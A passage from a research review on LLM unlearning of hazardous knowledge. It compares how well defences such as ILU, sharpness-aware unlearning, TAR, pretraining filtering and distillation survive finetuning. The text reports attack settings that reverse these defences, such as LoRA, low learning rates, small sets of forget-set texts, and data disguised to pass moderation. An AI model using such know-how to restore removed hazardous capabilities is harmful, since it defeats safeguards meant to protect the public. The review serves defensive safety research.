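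These results measure refusal in models that were never supposed to lose the knowledge, and the malicious data taught those models to comply with requests. The scores therefore can't show how much knowledge an unlearned model would recover from harmless and related data, though the toolkit includes WMDP and could be used to test unlearned models. The benign figures also come from the worst of many settings, so a typical developer who finetunes once, without trying to weaken refusal, would probably do less damage than 0.35 suggests.

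### Screening finetuning data by topic

A finetuning service could try to stop related-data finetuning by rejecting uploads about the unlearned subject. This would block influenza articles that someone might use to restore a model's knowledge of virology, but not mathematics problems, which can also undo unlearning.

Topic screening also fails if recovery depends on wording. In Yoon and colleagues' TOFU experiment, a screen that searched uploads for the forgotten authors would have blocked the ineffective data and passed the similarly worded questions that brought the names back. Topic screening looks more promising for hazardous knowledge, because text on the forgotten subject often restores that knowledge. The screen would still have to recognise the subject in every language, since German text restored most of what English text did.

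Dishonest customers can also disguise their data. Hossain and colleagues cite studies in which researchers made a model harmful by finetuning it on data that did not trigger the moderation on such services. Casper and colleagues list reliable detection of disguised data as an open technical problem.

No study in this literature seems to have measured how often topic screening rejects honest customers' finetuning data. The nearest evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who screened training documents for hazardous biology in two stages. First, a keyword filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list that included words such as "pathogen". This flagged 9.36% of the documents meant for the final phase of training. A classifier trained on expert-labelled documents then reviewed the flagged documents and reduced that share to 4.96%. The keyword filter alone would have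 rejected nearly twice as many documents as the two stages together, and O'Brien and colleagues say that even the combined approach erred on the side of removing too much.

Those percentages come from text on all subjects. At a hospital or a vaccine company, a much larger share of documents would mention pathogens, so the screen would most hinder the customers with the best reasons to finetune on biology. Barez and colleagues also raise the opposite problem, that a model may combine individually harmless pieces of information into something harmful. A screen that judges each document by itself would miss this.

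A provider could instead test the finetuned model. If its score on hazardous questions has risen, the provider can repeat the unlearning or withhold the model. This would catch hazardous knowledge restored by finetuning on mathematics as well as on virology, and customers whose finetuning restored nothing could keep their data and their model. But this approach requires a good test and is impossible once the weights are public.

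### What researchers recommend testing before release

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that evaluators assessing an open-weight model need to consider the worst case by analysing the harm it could do after malicious finetuning. Che and colleagues compare this to structural engineering, in which a building must withstand loads several times greater than its intended use would place on it.

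Casper and colleagues want evaluators to test other changes to a model besides finetuning, such as deleting some of its weights, storing them with less precision or merging it with another model. They note that results depend heavily on training settings and on how the tester asks the questions. They also warn against relying on tests by a defence's own developers, who often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of finetuning examples. In tests by other researchers, the best methods have resisted finetuning for only several hundred steps.

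Few developers run adversarial finetuning tests before releasing a model. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported doing so. There was also no standard procedure for these tests.

They also discuss releasing a model in stages, such as by offering a finetuning service before publishing the weights. They argue that a developer would typically not want to restrict the finetuning data at that stage, because the purpose is to see how people will misuse the open model. The developer could also use this stage to measure how often ordinary finetuning brings back forgotten knowledge, by testing the customised models for it.

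Proud and Fram judge that unlearning alone does not currently justify an open release. They wanted an edit that would remove a skill or a set of facts, spare neighbouring abilities and withstand finetuning, but no method they tried did all three. Five of their edits removed much of Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl while staying within their limits on other damage, but finetuning on just eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability in each case. They tested only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They believe that open-weight models are not yet capable enough for removal to be critical, which leaves some time to find better methods.

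## Can defences make unlearning hold equally well against both kinds of finetuning?

No defence added to unlearning in large language models has clearly held up against both kinds of finetuning. Several greatly reduce how much performance finetuning on unrelated data recovers, but finetuning on related data still restores much of what was lost, at least under some training settings. Keeping the knowledge out of the training data looks more reliable, though a developer can do that only before training the model.

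### What success would look like

Equal recovery is not a goal in itself, since both kinds of data might restore nearly everything. Success means that after either kind of finetuning the model does no better than a control model given the same data:

$$a_{\text{harmless}} \le c_{\text{harmless}} \quad \text{and} \quad a_{\text{related}} \le c_{\text{related}},$$

where $a$ is the unlearned model's score on the forgotten facts after finetuning and $c$ is the control's.

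The main studies of defences for language models did not run such a control on hazardous knowledge. The obvious substitute is the 25% expected from guessing, but this may be too strict for the biology questions in WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right. A control model could learn to do this from quiz-style data and score well above 25% without learning any biology.

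### Reducing the pull of unrelated data

Invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) adds a penalty to an existing unlearning method so that later finetuning on other tasks should disturb the result less. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, took the idea from invariant risk minimisation, a technique for training one model that is close to optimal in several settings at once. They treat each possible finetuning task as a setting. With a single finetuning dataset $D$, ILU minimises

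$$\ell_u(\theta) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w}\, \ell(w \cdot f_\theta;\, D)\,\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2.$$

Here $\ell_u$ is the usual unlearning objective, including its retain-set term, and $\ell$ is the ordinary prediction loss. The strength of the penalty is $\lambda$. The number $w$ multiplies the scores $f_\theta$ that the model gives to possible next tokens. It stays fixed at 1, and the penalty depends only on how the loss would change if $w$ changed.

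Write $z_k$ for the score of token $k$, $p_k$ for the probability the model gives it, and $y$ for the correct token. The slope for one prediction is then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y.$$

Raising $w$ slightly makes the model more confident in all its predictions, and lowering it makes the model less confident. If the slope averages zero over $D$, neither change would reduce the loss. The penalty is therefore low when the model's confidence on $D$ is about right.

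This is a rather weak condition. Changing $w$ has the same effect as rescaling the model's last layer, which is only one of the billions of directions in which finetuning can move the weights. A model could have zero penalty and still change a great deal when finetuned on $D$. The case for ILU therefore rests mainly on experiments.

### Mathematics problems or the forget set?

Wang and colleagues tried the penalty with an unrelated dataset, usually the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and with the WMDP forget set, which represents an attacker who trains on forgotten text. They applied each version to RMU and then finetuned the models on AGNews, a set of news articles to sort by topic. Both held up better than plain RMU, but the GSM8K version held up best. The same was true when they finetuned on other unrelated tasks.

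Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a conflict between the two parts of the objective. Unlearning makes the forget set harder to predict, while a penalty computed on that same set may push the model towards predicting it better. This seems plausible, but they tested finetuning on forgotten text only with the GSM8K version, so it is unknown whether the forget-set version, which represents that attack, would resist it better.

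Adding more unrelated datasets did not help. A penalty based on GSM8K, AGNews and WinoGrande (a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) gave almost the same protection as one based on GSM8K alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that several penalties are harder to satisfy together. The GSM8K penalty also protected against finetuning on tasks unlike GSM8K. The RMU model with ILU scored 36% on hazardous biology after finetuning on GSM8K, and averaged 35% after finetuning on five other tasks, including classifying film reviews and spotting duplicate questions.

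One dataset might be enough if different finetuning tasks tend to pull the weights back in similar directions. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of this by measuring the cosine between the weight change from unlearning and the weight change from later finetuning. The cosine is 1 if the changes have the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It was −0.41 for NPO and 0.09 for NPO with ILU, so finetuning partly reversed the change made by NPO but not the change made by NPO with ILU. This is consistent with the idea that finetuning undoes only changes that made the model worse at the finetuning task. But Wang and colleagues did not compare the finetuning tasks with one another, so the result does not show that different tasks pull in similar directions.

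### How much ILU protects

The next table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the hazardous biology questions, converted from Wang and colleagues' results. The original model scored 64%. Each figure for unrelated data is an average over six tasks and three points during finetuning. The related data were 60 texts from the forget set.

| Method | Before finetuning | After unrelated tasks | Recovery | After 60 forget-set texts | Recovery |
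|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 81% | 64% | 100% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% | 9% | 46% | 44% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 31% | 63% | 94% |
| NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% | 0% | 50% | 30% |

Adding ILU to RMU almost eliminated recovery from unrelated data and roughly halved recovery from related data. The gap between the two widened from 19 points to 35 because ILU helped more against unrelated data. Protection improved against both even as the gap grew, which is another reason not to judge a defence by the gap alone.

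After finetuning on GSM8K, the RMU model with ILU solved 42.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 42.4% for plain RMU. An honest user could therefore still adapt the model to unrelated tasks, so ILU did not protect it simply by preventing it from learning.

The 0% for NPO with ILU is less impressive than it looks because unlearning had lowered the model's score only to 44%, about halfway from its original score to random guessing. The model therefore had much less forgotten knowledge to recover.

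The two columns of recovery also come from very different amounts of training. Wang and colleagues finetuned on unrelated data until performance on the new task stopped improving, but made only one pass over the 60 forget-set texts. Training on more of the forgotten text, or making more passes over it, might have restored considerably more than 44%.

ILU also worked on news articles that a model had memorised. In one test, finetuning on WinoGrande raised an NPO model's score for reproducing BBC articles from 2.5 to 57.3, close to the original model's 58.4. The model with ILU scored 0 after the same finetuning. WinoGrande's pronoun puzzles contain nothing from those articles, so the NPO model's result is a particularly clear case of recovery from unrelated data.

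The outside evidence is less favourable. In the GSM8K test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score of the RMU model with ILU rose from 34.0% to 57.8%, a recovery of 61%, compared with 9% in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Both used school mathematics, but the base models differed, and the amount of finetuning may have differed too. ILU's low recovery from unrelated data does not seem to hold reliably across models.

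### Making the neighbouring weights forget too

Sharpness-aware unlearning is aimed more directly at finetuning on forgotten text. Finetuning moves a model to nearby weights, so Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, look for weights whose neighbours also perform badly on the forget set. They adapted sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique that developers normally use to help a model do well on new data. Their objective is

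$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \rho} \; \ell_f(\theta + \delta;\, D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta;\, D_r).$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten the forget set $D_f$, and $\ell_r$ is the usual loss on the retain set $D_r$. The weight change $\delta$ represents an attack, and $\rho$ limits its size. The inner maximisation finds the small change that best restores the forgotten material, and the outer minimisation trains the model to withstand it.

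Finding the worst change exactly would be expensive. For a small $\rho$, though, the forget loss rises fastest along its own gradient, so

$$\delta^* \approx \rho\, \frac{\nabla \ell_f(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla \ell_f(\theta) \rVert_2}.$$

Each training step then works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the forget loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights temporarily by a distance $\rho$ in that direction, which partly undoes the forgetting.
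3. Calculate the forget gradient again at the shifted weights.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with this second gradient and the ordinary retain gradient.

Putting $\delta^*$ back into the objective shows what this achieves. The forget loss becomes approximately

$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\, \lVert \nabla \ell_f(\theta) \rVert_2,$$

so training also reduces the slope of the forget loss. On a flat stretch, a small step in any direction changes the forgetting very little. The value of $\rho$ has to be chosen with care. In a test on Harry Potter text, 0.001 gave little protection, while 0.1 damaged the model's retained knowledge.

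Fan, Jia and colleagues added SAM to three unlearning methods, then finetuned the models for one pass over 20, 40 or 60 forget-set texts. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous biology questions. Recovery is relative to the 64% accuracy that Wang and colleagues report for the same original model.

| Method | Before | After 20 texts | After 40 | After 60 | Recovery after 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
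| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 97% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 76% |
| Gradient difference | 27% | 55% | 63% | 64% | 100% |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 28% | 35% | 55% | 56% | 78% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 63% | 64% | 100% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% | 87% |

SAM combined with NPO or gradient difference helped a lot against finetuning on 20 texts, but much of that advantage was gone by 60 texts. This is probably because SAM protects only a small neighbourhood of the unlearned weights, and longer finetuning can move the model out of it.

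Variety in the data mattered as well as the amount of training. Two runs each presented 60 texts in total, but three passes over 20 texts brought the NPO model with SAM to 41%, while one pass over 60 different texts brought it to 55%. An attacker seems to gain more from collecting more text than from repeating the same text.

SAM helped RMU least. Fan, Jia and colleagues point out that RMU changes only three layers, while finetuning can change every layer. Protecting the layers before those three as well made the model more resistant, but it still recovered 87% after finetuning on 60 texts.

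They also tested NPO with and without SAM against finetuning on 60 examples of GSM8K, AGNews or film reviews. The model with SAM kept more of its unlearning in every case. They show these results only in a chart, so the recovery from unrelated data is uncertain, and so is the gap between it and the recovery from related data. Sixty examples is also very few for unrelated data, since GSM8K alone contains thousands of problems and an ordinary user would probably finetune on far more than that.

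### Two incompatible results for SAM

Wang and colleagues repeated the test of RMU with SAM, using the same base model and again finetuning for one pass over 60 forget-set texts. They report a score equivalent to 40% accuracy after finetuning, whereas Fan, Jia and colleagues found 60%. These scores correspond to recoveries of 20% and 87%, respectively. The two groups' results for plain RMU agree, so a difference in attack strength is unlikely to explain the gap.

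Both papers score forgetting as 1 minus accuracy. The reported values, 0.60 and 0.40, add up to 1, so one of them may be an accuracy entered by mistake as a forgetting score, though this is only a guess. The possible error matters for the comparison with ILU, since 44% recovery looks poor beside 20% but good beside 87%. Until someone repeats the experiment, we can't reliably say which of the two defences resists related data better.

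### Practising against attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) includes simulated finetuning attacks in the training of the defence. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that has already unlearned the hazardous material and then minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}}).$$

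The first term measures how well the defence survives, averaged over a set of attacks. These attacks are finetuning runs of 64 steps, most on hazardous text and some on a mixture of hazardous and retained text. The second term preserves the model's other abilities by keeping its predictions and activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

Calculating exactly how the starting weights affect the result of 64 training steps would take too much memory. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They finetune a copy of the model, calculate the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ at the copy's weights, and apply that gradient to the original. They repeat this 750 times.

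The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried an obvious option, maximising the attacker's prediction loss, but the model learned to make the loss very high for only the first few attack steps, after which it quickly fell. Maximising entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its predictions over all possible tokens, worked better. The attacker's loss then stayed high throughout the simulated runs, and in some tests for hundreds of steps beyond them.

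### TAR's results by type of finetuning

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks on unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most lasting 500 steps. Before any attack, the TAR model scored 28.1% on hazardous biology questions, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. After the attacks, TAR averaged 35.2% and RMU averaged 64.9%, but scores varied widely between attacks.

| Finetuning data and settings | TAR score after finetuning | Recovery |
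|---|---|---|
| Text like the forget set, usual settings | 25% | None |
| Hazardous biology text absent from TAR's training | 24% | None |
| Retain set | 24% | None |
| Forget-set text, then retain-set text | 28% to 30% | Up to 4% |
| Forget-set text, Adadelta optimiser | 43% to 44% | 35% to 38% |
| Forget-set text, learning rate that falls and restarts | 52% to 53% | 56% to 59% |
| Forget-set text, learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 60% to 61% | 75% to 78% |
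| Forget-set text, LoRA | 62% to 68% | 80% to 94% |

With the usual settings, TAR blocked recovery from both the forget set and the retain set. But an attacker could undo most of the protection simply by using LoRA or a learning rate a tenth as large. The same LoRA attacks brought the RMU model to 69% or 70%, so TAR gave little extra protection against them. TAR's chemistry and cybersecurity versions were less vulnerable, reaching 32% to 38% after LoRA, compared with 46% to 48% without any defence.

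TAR's training simulated only finetuning of all the weights, at learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $4 \times 10^{-5}$. It seems to protect mainly against attacks that resemble the simulated ones. An earlier version scored 58.7% after a two-stage attack that used both retained and forgotten text. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a similar attack to the training, the score fell to 29.7%. They take this as evidence that a developer can fix particular weaknesses. But an attacker can keep looking for new ones after the model is released.

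To test harmless data, Tamirisa and colleagues finetuned the biology model on economics text. Its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%, a recovery of 5%. Finetuning on forget-set text at the same learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-6}$, recovered at least 75%. TAR therefore appears to leave a gap of around 70 points between the two kinds of finetuning at this learning rate, though the runs may have differed in length and the hazardous text could have taught the model some answers rather than restoring them.

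Wang and colleagues tested TAR on their six unrelated tasks and also found a recovery of about 5%, compared with 7% for NPO with ILU. TAR took 7,442 minutes to train, or just over five days, while NPO with ILU took about two hours. If unrelated finetuning were the only concern, ILU would therefore be a much quicker option.

### Does TAR remove knowledge or break the model?

Low scores of 24% or 25% after finetuning on hazardous text are weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Tamirisa and colleagues report that general ability was also low after the attacks that failed, which means finetuning often broke the model, and a broken model can score low even if it retains the knowledge. They consider this acceptable because preserving the model's usefulness is the attacker's problem.

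The model improved normally when finetuned on economics, but Tamirisa and colleagues warn that an honest user could also end up with a poor model if their data contains some of the forgotten material. A hospital or vaccine company would be much more exposed to this than a bank. The defence also lowers accuracy on other subjects before anyone finetunes the model. The biology version scored 54.7%, compared with 67.3% for the original model.

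Other researchers have found further weaknesses in TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues found its resistance to 1,000 steps of finetuning depended on the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced their earlier, more consistent results to a software bug that reused example orders from TAR's own training. After they fixed the bug, resistance to 500 steps remained consistent for most attacks. Che and colleagues found that TAR badly damaged a model's ability to hold a conversation, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that it gave image classifiers no extra resistance.

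### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can avoid the problem of suppressed knowledge by leaving that knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text about hazardous biology and some without it. The filtering used less than 1% of the training computation. They compared the filtered models with models trained on all the text and then modified with circuit breaking.

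They used two versions of the hazardous biology test that leave less room for guessing tricks. One leaves out every question that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868 questions. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each possible answer separately, so the model never sees the options side by side. On the second version, the filtered models scored near chance before any finetuning.

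For harmful finetuning, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on two passes over the WMDP biology forget set, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, using both LoRA and finetuning of all the weights. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the best earlier defences. Unlike circuit breaking, they also resisted finetuning on WikiText. O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores without giving exact values, so a recovery figure can't be calculated from them.

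This is the closest any defence for language models has come to matching a control, because a filtered model is almost a control by construction. If it gains knowledge from the forget set during finetuning, then apart from anything the filter missed, it must have learned most of that knowledge from the finetuning data, which filtering cannot prevent.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and showed the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, as intended, but every combination of defences they tried failed when the models were finetuned before the same test.

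They also trained the models on false information about hazardous biology, expecting it to provide further protection. This training had no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about biology to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

These results come from fairly weak models, which O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on the standard biology test. It is not known whether filtering works as well for much stronger models, which might infer more of the missing knowledge from the biology left in their training data. Filtering also doesn't help a developer who has already trained a model and doesn't want to start again.

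### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

Distillation might give a developer with an existing model some of the benefits of filtering. The developer would apply ordinary unlearning, then train a new network from random weights to imitate the unlearned model. Because the new network learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, it cannot acquire knowledge that remains in the old weights but does not affect those outputs.

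The evidence for this comes from small networks, chiefly those of Lee and colleagues. Their distilled network relearned Korean about as slowly as the control. O'Brien and colleagues describe that work as a proof of concept that used models of up to 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of harmful finetuning. Distillation also protected Kodama and colleagues' tiny logic networks against training on other clauses.

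Two difficulties remain for larger models. The unlearning has to hide the knowledge well in the unlearned model's outputs, because the new network could learn any traces left there. Training a large network to imitate another also takes a lot of compute, though possibly less than repeating all of pretraining. None of these experiments tested whether a distilled model of realistic size recovers hazardous knowledge when finetuned on unrelated text.

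### Comparing the defences

The table shows recovery where the published figures allow it. A dash means the researchers reported no test of that case. The first five rows concern hazardous biology in Zephyr-7B or Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Defence | Recovery, unrelated data | Budget, unrelated data | Recovery, related data | Budget, related data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU with ILU | 9%; 61% in the GSM8K test | Six tasks until performance levelled off; not stated | 44% | 60 texts, one pass |
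| NPO with ILU | 0% | Six tasks until performance levelled off | 30% | 60 texts, one pass |
| NPO with SAM | Less than NPO; chart only | 60 examples, one pass | 76% | 60 texts, one pass |
| RMU with SAM | — | — | 87%, or 20% according to Wang and colleagues | 60 texts, one pass |
| TAR | 5% | Economics text, two passes | 0% to 94%, depending on settings | 500 steps |
| Minor components with CIR (cybersecurity) | — | — | 18% | Training on other forgotten facts |
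| Rewording the forget set (TOFU) | — | — | No names recovered | Similar questions about other authors |
| Pretraining filter | No rise | WikiText, same settings as related data | Strong resistance; chart only | About 10,000 steps |
| Distillation | — | — | About as slow as the control | Up to 500 steps |

The gap cannot be calculated for the rows with a dash under unrelated data. Fan, Wang and colleagues found models that resisted finetuning on related text but not on mathematics problems, so the low figure for minor components does not guarantee that unlearning will hold when an honest user finetunes the model on unrelated data. The weight-distance defences for image classifiers also lack a result for unrelated data, because Siddiqui and colleagues finetuned only on pictures from the classes the network already knew.

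The complete rows still don't provide a fair ranking. ILU was tested with long finetuning on unrelated tasks but only 60 related texts, so its real gap could well be larger than 35 points. TAR's worst results came from LoRA and a low learning rate. Wang and colleagues chose learning rates to suit the new task and did not search for the settings that would best undo ILU, so it is unclear whether ILU has the same weakness as TAR.

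The table also doesn't show which of these defences, if any, comes close to a filtered model on hazardous knowledge after both kinds of finetuning. Testing this would require finetuning the defended models and a filtered model on the same related and unrelated data, over the same range of learning rates, with both LoRA and full finetuning. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers could now run this comparison without the expense of pretraining.
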